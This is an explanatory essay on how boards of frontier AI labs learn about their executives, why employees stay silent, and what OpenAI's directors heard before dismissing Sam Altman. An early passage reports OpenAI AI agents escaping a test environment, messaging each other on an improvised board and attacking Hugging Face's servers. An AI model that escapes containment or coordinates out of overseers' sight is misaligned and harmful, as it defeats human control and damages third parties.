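# Why AI lab employees hesitate to report concerns about their leaders, and what boards learn as a result

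## How a lab's board finds out what its leaders are doing

A board of directors oversees a company's executives. It hires and can fire the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and owes legal duties to the company and its owners. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier labs, also have boards. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a separate body with a public mission chooses most or all of the directors.

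Most directors are outsiders with other jobs. They do not attend the meetings where executives settle a launch date or read the company's internal messages. A few times a year they receive papers and presentations, which the chief executive's staff usually prepare. This works tolerably for revenue or hiring, since directors can compare the figures with last quarter's, but it works badly when the board needs to know about the chief executive. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes a podcast interview in which she called the chief executive "your main source of information about the company" and said that a board that cannot trust that person's word is in an impossible position.

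Staff have information that a board needs. They run the tests, know which ones the company cut short, and hear what a leader tells different teams. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else."

That summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, assembled a chronology largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. In May an OpenAI team noticed that agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not grasp what this meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation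 and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed the tests. OpenAI made the attack's origin public on 21 July. The critics could not establish whether the directors responsible for safety had heard about any of the earlier failures. Nothing in the chronology suggests that any employee kept quiet out of fear. The people closest to the problem seem to have thought it minor, and that alone can prevent a board from learning about it.

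*Voice* means raising a concern with someone who could act on it, inside or outside the company. *Silence* means withholding a concern, whether from fear, a belief that nothing will change, loyalty or self-interest. Directors cannot easily tell silence from contentment, because they receive no complaints in either case.

### The routes to a director

A board learns most of what it knows from executives' reports. The chief executive and a few deputies decide what goes into them, how to frame it and when the board sees it. Directors can ask for more, but they have to know there is something to ask about.

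Committees let a few directors go deeper into one subject and question the people who do the work. The board chooses a committee's members, but the company supplies the documents and often the support staff. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more data had delayed others, all without pushback. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has any dedicated staff. OpenAI agreed with the state attorneys general who reviewed its restructuring that the company would give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, so the overseers depend on the company for their own analysts.

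A *formal channel* is a set procedure for reporting concerns, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee's address. Whoever receives a report controls whether directors see it, and a complaint about the chief executive may go to a lawyer or personnel officer who works for the chief executive. Sending reports directly to a committee of outside directors avoids this problem, provided the committee has someone to investigate them.

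An *informal channel* is private contact between a member of staff and a director outside any set procedure, such as a dinner, a text message or a call to a former colleague. Nobody controls it in advance. It favours senior people, who already know the directors, and gives employees no procedure to point to if someone later objects. Korbak and colleagues write that Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies, in discussion with board members and senior executives, on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI maintains that it fired Balesni and two other safety researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. On either account, Balesni's contact with directors did not settle what he was allowed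 to do.

A lab's outside financial auditors examine its accounts, and in a listed company the board's audit committee must hire and supervise them. Outside safety assessors work under a contract that the lab's managers normally negotiate, so the managers set the scope. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside a lab. Altman publicly promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and on 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalising the contracts. Whether these evaluators will inform directors depends on who receives their findings under those contracts.

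The company does not control the press or the courts. Journalists and their sources decide what gets published, and judges can compel documents and sworn testimony that no executive would have volunteered. But information from both tends to come late. The public learned of the safety committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to answer questions in a lawsuit brought by someone else.

### Who oversees the main labs

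Most of the detailed public information about boards and staff at AI labs concerns OpenAI, because litigation and reporting have revealed far more about it than about its rivals. The shortage of information about other labs is not evidence that their staff speak freely.

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company the Foundation has controlled since October 2025. Directors of a PBC, or public benefit corporation, must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. According to an earlier assessment by Not For Private Gain, only the Foundation can appoint directors, but it is not the only party that can remove them.

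The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI company consist of nearly the same people. Altman sits on both, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The bankers David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain noted that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers. For months, Kolter was the only director who served on the Foundation's board but not the company's. In September the Foundation announced a second, Paul Christiano, a founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His appointment appears to meet a deadline OpenAI had accepted in the restructuring. Kolter and Christiano both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. The overlap matters because a nonprofit board made up of the company's own directors mostly hears what the company's board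 hears, from the same executives.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, can require the company to hold back a model. OpenAI has not published how it defines the "safety and security" decisions this power covers. Christiano joined the committee as well as the board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he at least knows which questions to ask the people who now do that work. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he does not think the AI industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

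Korbak and colleagues also addressed their letter to two other bodies, which they described as sharing oversight of safety. One is the Safety Advisory Group, which works inside the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, the group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then advises management, which decides. The group can therefore inform the board's committee but cannot replace it. The other is the Mission Advisory Council, whose members and powers are not given in OpenAI's account of its structure.

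Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic's filing for the listing. The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining board seats.

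That majority is four seats of seven, and the trust has less control over the fourth. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust picks three directors outright and nominates the board's seventh director. It can neither seat nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The trust had not filled all its seats before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post of 7 October by loops (2026), showed three directors chosen by the trust and one vacancy.

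Anthropic's board is an awkward place for an employee to report concerns about the company's leaders. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. She also sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq rules allow because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company". The board's safety and risk committee has no founder on it. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust is further removed from staff than the directors are. It cannot dismiss the chief executive and can act only by changing the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Employees will hold shares with votes on a few matters, and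 Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Those votes give staff some power but don't inform directors of what staff have seen.

The other large labs have no comparable body. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who is also an Alphabet director. A DeepMind researcher's concern would ordinarily pass through both men before reaching an outside director. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also sit on Alphabet's board and together control most of the votes that elect it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds a majority of the votes. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX, which Musk runs and controls, in early 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, according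 to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An employee at Meta or SpaceX with a complaint about Zuckerberg or Musk would therefore be taking it to directors he can replace.

### What the law asks directors to find out

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts have held since the 1990s that directors may not simply wait for bad news. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to resolve claims over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system, so that evidence of lawbreaking reaches them in time. Directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as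 making no attempt to set up a system.

For two decades shareholders almost never met that standard, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave them a way to do so. Blue Bell Creameries, a family-controlled ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, no board committee oversaw food safety, managers were not required to bring safety problems to the directors, and the minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety, although managers had received worrying test results for years. The directors answered that executives briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to create a board-level system for monitoring risks central to the business.

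Model safety is roughly as central to a frontier lab as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, but the directors' duty concerns compliance with law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risk, so how far it applies to a lab depends on how much of model safety the law regulates. A board can also satisfy the duty with reports that executives write, as long as a procedure requires those reports. Neither case requires directors to give staff a way to reach them without going through management.

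The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a company listed on a US exchange to have procedures for receiving complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to submit them confidentially and anonymously. Controlled companies are not exempt from this requirement.

| Lab | Delaware oversight duty | Anonymous accounting complaints to the audit committee |
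|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for the directors of OpenAI Group PBC | Not required while the company stays private |
| Anthropic | Yes | Required since it listed in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, for Alphabet's directors | Required of Alphabet |
| Meta | Yes, as long as it remains a Delaware company | Required |
| xAI | No, because SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024 | Required of SpaceX since it listed in June 2026 |

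An Anthropic engineer who suspects the finance team of booking revenue early now has a guaranteed, anonymous way to reach outside directors. The federal rule behind that guarantee doesn't cover concerns that an executive misdescribed a safety test to the board, so any protected way to report those has to come from the company's own policy or the newer state laws on reporting AI risks.

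## Three explanations of why boards hear so little

Lab employees can reach a director without a formal procedure, by writing to one or asking a senior colleague to pass word on, and several people at OpenAI have done so. People disagree about why this happens so rarely or achieves so little. Helen Toner and a number of former lab employees blame fear of how leaders might respond, along with contracts that forbid criticism. OpenAI says that its staff debate openly and that it dismisses people only for mishandling secrets. Toner and her former fellow director Tasha McCauley have also argued that directors can know enough and still lose to a chief executive whom investors and staff want to keep. Staff can be frightened and boards weak at the same time, as Toner believes, but the two problems need different remedies.

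### Fear and contracts

In an interview on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, Toner said that coverage of Altman's dismissal and return had missed "how scared people are to go against Sam". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) reports that Toner described staff who had seen Altman retaliate against critics, including themselves, and who feared what he might do next. *Retaliation* means harming an employee for raising a concern, for example through dismissal, demotion, lost equity or exclusion. It can also make other employees reluctant to speak after they see what happened to someone who did, which is called a *chilling effect*.

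Toner lost her board seat in that dispute, and she named none of the frightened people, so outsiders cannot tell how many there were. But she had talked to them as a director. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, discussed the reasons for the dismissal in his reply, as Zeff quotes it, and did not address her claim about fear.

A week later thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the law requires labs to disclose very little, so insiders are among the few people who can hold the labs to account. Broad confidentiality agreements let those insiders complain only to the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary protections for *whistleblowers*, current or former insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on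 it, helped little because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the employees involved nothing illegal.

The signatories asked the labs for four commitments. The labs would stop using *non-disparagement clauses*, contract terms that forbid criticising the company, to block criticism about risk, and stop threatening employees' vested equity to enforce them. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would allow open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets. They would not retaliate against anyone who went public after the other routes had failed. OpenAI had by then withdrawn exit terms that put departing employees' equity at risk.

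All four of the signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names. Of the seven people who signed openly, six had already left the lab they were identified with, and the only current employee was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This is some evidence that current employees expected to suffer for signing openly, but not that they would have.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises lab staff who are considering reporting something, adds that a company policy's promise not to retaliate generally gives an employee nothing to enforce in court, because most American employers can dismiss people at will. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab, but found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders and warned that well-informed insiders might still avoid the channel.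 AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But if most people who report anything start inside the company, they will account for most of the retaliation cases even when reporting inside is no riskier than reporting outside.

If fear is the main cause, criticism of leaders should come mostly from former employees, anonymous sources and people too senior to dismiss quietly. Reports should fall after a company visibly punishes someone for speaking up, and rise when it lifts restrictions on what staff can say or adds a reporting channel they trust. Complaints should also arrive in clusters, because people who were afraid to go first will follow someone who does. Evidence that ordinary employees regularly accuse executives by name and keep their jobs would count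 heavily against this explanation.

### Open debate and necessary secrets

OpenAI took the opposing position in a statement on 9 October 2026, after dismissing Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Its research leaders wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." They described daily safety debates that were "often spirited and highly critical" and promised to be forgiving of good-faith mistakes. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reprints the statement.

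Some evidence supports this. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had identified himself as an OpenAI employee and put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow frontier development, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab staff. Mowshowitz collected these posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* as evidence of what the company had lost. They are equally good evidence that OpenAI tolerated a lot of public dissent, at least until October.

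Labs have reasons for strict secrecy apart from the case of these three people. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where the company trains its models. They alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two start-ups based in China, one of them his own, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Shortly before the OpenAI dismissals, the authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports. A lab that has to worry about rivals and foreign states can't easily exempt well-meaning employees from its secrecy rules. It can't reliably check their motives,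 and it loses control of a design even when the leak is to a friendly outside researcher.

OpenAI is also not the only lab with such a secrecy rule. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, notes that when Anthropic gave the evaluation nonprofit METR employee-like access in October 2026, it withheld model architectures because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI's investigation concerned the same kind of information. Even the Right to Warn signatories accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, and that staff should raise concerns internally first once an adequate anonymous process exists. The dispute is over who decides what counts as a secret and whether a company applies its rule more strictly to critics than to everyone else.

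OpenAI's leaders did not discuss what directors hear, but their position implies that a healthy company's board should hear little. If staff can argue with managers every day, most concerns get settled long before they need a director. Staff who want to go higher can, as Balesni did with his proposal on readable reasoning.

This explanation predicts that people who criticise the company but keep to its rules will stay and get promoted, and that people who leak to a journalist or a future employer for reasons other than criticism will lose their jobs just as quickly. If it is right, the company should also be able to point to a rule that was already in writing and tell each dismissed person which part they broke. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Employers have ordinary reasons to keep personnel matters private, but those reasons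 are weaker when the person asking is the one who was dismissed.

This position doesn't account for concerns about leaders. OpenAI's statement describes debates about safety and research, and Korbak's and Balesni's posts were about the direction of the company or the whole industry. A company could welcome such arguments and still punish an employee who told a director that the chief executive had lied.

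Even a fair dismissal can silence people, because colleagues see the dismissal but not the evidence. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) give the hostile reading that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Koch runs AIWI, so he is unlikely to give the company the benefit of the doubt, but an employee deciding whether to talk to an evaluator has little more information than he does.

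### Directors who know and cannot act

Toner and McCauley made the case about weak boards in *The Economist* in May 2024, six months after leaving OpenAI's board. In their account, the directors eventually learned what they needed to. BGR reports that senior leaders had brought them "grave concerns", including a belief that Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". The directors dismissed Altman, but he was chief executive again within days. According to Channel Futures, Toner and McCauley concluded that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself had failed despite every advantage, and that governments had to regulate the labs.

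A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors could remove the chief executive without asking any investor. But a legal power to dismiss someone is of little use if the company's funding and workforce go with him. Microsoft, the largest investor, wanted Altman back. Employees stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming *tender offer*, an organised sale in which employees of a private company can sell their shares to investors. Toner says they also came to believe that OpenAI would not survive unless he returned. Microsoft and the employees could defeat the directors without disputing their findings.

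On The Verge's *Decoder* podcast in November 2026, Toner said she would of course vote to dismiss Altman again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favours different structures that involve more people. Her argument therefore depends less on Altman's character. In September she had applied it to the industry, naming Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta as companies in the same race. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she asks whether the public can trust any of them to act safely with "a competitor breathing down their neck". Under that pressure, even a perfectly informed board would have to decide whether to let its company fall behind.

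Directors who have lost a fight have an interest in believing that nobody could have won it. The 2023 board told only its lawyers what it was planning, and its public explanation was a single vague sentence about Altman's candour. A board that had prepared its case and explained it to staff might have held out. OpenAI's present directors also have some power, if Zico Kolter's testimony is right that his committee twice obtained the delay it asked for, though delaying a model is a much smaller demand than replacing a chief executive.

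If weak boards are the main cause, we would expect to find directors who knew about a problem well before they acted on it, or who never acted. Leaders would keep their jobs despite well-founded complaints, and directors who did act would lose their seats. Better reporting channels would bring in more reports without changing the outcomes.

### Exit, voice and the two reasons for silence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can use voice, which he defined as an attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". He argued that easy exit weakens voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children, so the school loses the people most likely to complain.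 Safety researchers who resign from a lab may weaken voice in the same way. Their departure can alert the public, but it removes the colleagues best able to tell a director what is wrong.

Hirschman argues that loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. Voice also carries more weight when the speaker could plausibly leave. Large holdings of unsold shares make any one employee's threat to leave less credible, but a whole workforce can still make that threat, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 when about 95% of staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return. That letter, in support of the chief executive, was probably the most effective use of voice in the company's history.

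Hirschman also considered people who cannot fully exit, because the organisation's decisions will affect them wherever they go. His example was officials who stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration despite their doubts about the Vietnam War, because each thought policy would be worse without him. Similarly, a safety researcher who leaves a lab still has to live with whatever it builds. That is a strong reason to stay, and the researcher may keep quiet about a leader in order to remain useful. A director cannot tell this silence from silence caused by fear.

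Hirschman wrote mainly about individuals. The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked in *Organizational Silence* (2000) why a whole workforce goes quiet about problems that many of its members can see. They argued that many managers dislike bad news, especially from below, and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers keep decisions to themselves, create few ways for criticism to reach them and react badly when it does. Employees swap stories about those reactions until they share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort. Morrison and Milliken called this a climate of silence. The theory, which their article did not test, explains how one dismissal could quieten hundreds of people who never met the person dismissed.

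A frightened employee thinks a complaint might work but would bring them too much harm, while one who thinks complaining is futile may feel perfectly safe. Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos drew a similar line in 2001 between quiescence, in which people suffer in silence but would speak if conditions improved, and acquiescence, in which they have given up. They regarded acquiescence as the deeper state. Anonymity, legal protection and less restrictive contracts address fear, but they do little for people who have given up. Those people need to see that an earlier complaint had some effect.

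The fear and weak-board explanations are connected, because staff who see a complaint to the directors change nothing have good reason not to report the next one. A board that cannot act will therefore hear less over time.

### What speaking has to be worth

Fear and futility together can deter an employee from reporting an executive to the board. Suppose, for illustration, that the employee estimates a 20% chance of retaliation and a resulting loss of 100 units in pay, shares and future work. The expected loss is 20 units. If the report has only a 5% chance of changing anything, the change must be worth at least 400 units to the employee, four times the possible loss, for reporting to be worthwhile, since 5% of 400 is 20.

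Cutting the risk of retaliation to 5% reduces the expected loss to 5 units, so the change needs to be worth only 100. Leaving the risk at 20% and raising the chance of change to 20% also gives 100. Lawmakers and company lawyers can reduce the risk, while the chance of change depends mostly on the directors. If the employee thought the chance of change was 1%, the change would need to be worth 500 even with the risk cut to 5%.

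Speaking as a group lowers the risk and raises the chance of change. If signing with colleagues halved the risk to 10% and raised the chance of change to 20%, the threshold would fall to 50. This may be why so much criticism from lab staff arrives as open letters.

This calculation assumes that employees decide by weighing gains and losses, but people sometimes speak because they could not live with having kept quiet. It also overstates the incentive to speak, because most of the benefit of stopping a dangerous decision goes to strangers while the employee bears the whole loss. Employees also act on the risk they perceive. If OpenAI has never punished anyone for raising concerns but half its staff believe that it has, those staff will behave as if the 20% risk were real.

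### What a quiet inbox is worth

A second illustrative example shows what silence tells a board. Suppose directors think it 30% likely that serious misconduct is going on. In a company where employees are afraid to report, there is a 20% chance that a complaint reaches the board if there is misconduct, and a 5% chance if there is none, since some complaints are mistaken. Among 1,000 such companies, 300 have misconduct, and 240 of their boards hear nothing. Of the 700 companies without misconduct, 665 boards hear nothing. So 905 boards hear nothing, and 240 of them, about 27%, are at companies with misconduct. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the directors' estimate only from 30% to about 27%.

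If staff instead speak readily, the probability that a board hears a complaint is 0.8 when there is misconduct and 0.1 when there is none. Only 60 of the 300 boards with misconduct then hear nothing, compared with 630 of the clean ones. Hearing nothing now means about a 9% chance of misconduct, so directors can reasonably relax a little. However, twice as many clean companies, 70 instead of 35, have to deal with an unfounded complaint.

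The dangerous mistake is for directors of the fearful company to believe executives' assurances that everyone speaks freely, because they will then take silence to mean a 9% chance of a problem when the chance is 27%. A single complaint would raise the estimate to about 63% in the fearful company and 77% in the open one. Toner and McCauley say OpenAI's directors did hear complaints in 2023, but most of those directors still lost their seats.

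### Where the explanations part

| | Fear and contracts | Open debate, strict secrecy | Weak boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did leaders punish people for speaking? | Yes, and colleagues noticed | No, they punished breaches of confidentiality | Perhaps, but it explains little |
| Did informal word inform directors? | Late, and only through senior people | Staff could always use it, and seldom needed to | Yes, and they failed to act or could not make it stick |
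| What did staff support for leaders mean? | Partly pressure and fear | Real confidence | Whatever it meant, it took away the board's power |
| Would formal protection help? | Yes, if it covers complaints about the chief executive | Not much, because staff already speak | Not until directors can act on what they hear |

Some of the evidence fits more than one explanation. A dismissal that follows criticism could be retaliation behind a *pretext*, a stated reason that conceals the real one, or it could have happened for the reason OpenAI gave. The timing can't show which without a comparison with employees who broke the same rule but had never criticised anyone. The 2023 staff letter is just as hard to interpret, because the signatures don't show who signed out of admiration and who signed to protect a share sale.

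Strengthening formal protection is a better test, because a company can do it while keeping everything else roughly the same. If complaints about executives then rose, staff had been holding back, and if those complaints led to nothing, the problem would be the board. Running the test requires someone to count the complaints and publish the number, but AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's January 2026 policy about regularly reporting the channel's use to the board, staff or public.

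## What OpenAI's directors heard before they dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI did not announce an anonymous reporting hotline until March 2024, so there are no hotline complaints from 2023 to count. But several people involved in Altman's dismissal have since testified about what they told the board and when. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival lab, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its purpose as a charity, and jurors in Oakland, California, heard the testimony in spring 2026.

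The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever, who had compiled the complaints, voted with the three outsiders to dismiss Altman.

Almost every witness had something at stake. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, and Sutskever have each since founded their own lab. Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the dismissal. Sutskever gave damaging evidence about Altman even though he also had a financial interest in OpenAI. In a deposition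 on 1 October 2025, he said that he still held a stake in the company, that its value had risen since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim in May. The judge had remarked that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*. But the jurors were judging Musk's claims about what had happened to the charity, so they could reject those and still think that Altman had misled his directors.

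### What the executives' reports left out

Toner said in a May 2024 interview, excerpted in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Altman appears to accept this, but says that OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical post, adds that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, didn't know about the launch either. It argues that the omission was misconduct only if Altman broke a rule the board had set, and nobody has published such a rule.

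That seems fair about ChatGPT, which almost nobody expected to matter so much. But the directors evidently thought someone should have told them. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reports.

Altman also legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. Toner says he never told the board, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI replied that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to get started, that it always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. He had given up ownership by April 2024. Even so, the directors didn't know that their chief executive held the fund in his own name, which a routine declaration of directors' interests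 should have revealed. According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal article on the dismissal, which lawyers showed to Sutskever at his deposition, a director found out by overhearing a conversation at a dinner party.

In the most serious charge, Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She gave no details then, and the sceptical post reasonably listed the charge as potentially important but unsupported. According to Courthouse News, McCauley gave an example in her video deposition. She said Altman had told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had gone through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release, when only one had. Hagey reports that Toner discovered the discrepancy by asking to see the approvals.

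Murati described another incident involving the deployment safety board. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, one of the company's senior lawyers, found that his account differed from Altman's, and sent the model through the review.

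Bret Taylor replied to Toner that an outside law firm had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security. That finding is about the directors' motives, and a director who cares mainly about whether the chief executive tells the truth can still discover through a safety question that he doesn't.

The directors also learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its public release, without the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the employee stopped a director in the hallway on the way out to talk about it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian release among the red flags that led to the dismissal. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on preparing for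 advanced AI, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. The comparison is a reasonable answer to Musk, but it has no bearing on what OpenAI's directors should have heard.

Directors discovered another alleged deception by talking to each other. In October 2023 Toner co-published a policy paper that looked critical of OpenAI and kinder to Anthropic. She says Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. The New York Times reported that he told them McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection. The sceptical post points out that the anonymous accounts in the press could all come from Toner and McCauley, and that the directors never published the notes they compared. Sutskever testified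 that he had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point also supported removing Toner. Whether Altman misreported McCauley's opinion to get Toner removed is still disputed.

Toner says Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any one incident, so the directors decided to dismiss him only after years of incidents. This partly explains why the board complained about ChatGPT but took no drastic action for another year. A single odd omission doesn't justify dismissing a chief executive, and a board that hears about only a few may take a long time to see a pattern.

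Executives did pass on some bad news. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal staff forum and took details about OpenAI's technology. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that executives told the whole company at a meeting that April and informed the directors, but did not tell the public or the police. The break-in would have been hard to keep from the board once every employee knew about it. The omissions Toner complains of concerned Altman's own interests or decisions.

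### What two executives said in private

Murati first took her complaints to Altman. On 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, she wrote a list of criticisms of his management and apparently gave it to him. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes from the list. Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn", and that the company talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. She also asked Altman to raise his concerns with her directly, because she didn't want to hear them from others.

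OpenAI's leaders say this sort of frank internal criticism is normal there, and Murati kept her job. But Sutskever's memo to the board a year later contained a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". It relied on evidence from Murati and did not include Altman's side of the story.

Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, was slow to share his own concerns with the outside directors. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he proposed it. Asked what he had been waiting for, he said he needed a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He objected to the word "planning" because removing Altman had not seemed feasible until then. Three directors, Zilis, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd, left for various reasons during 2023, leaving a board of six on which Sutskever and the three outsiders could outvote Altman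 and Brockman.

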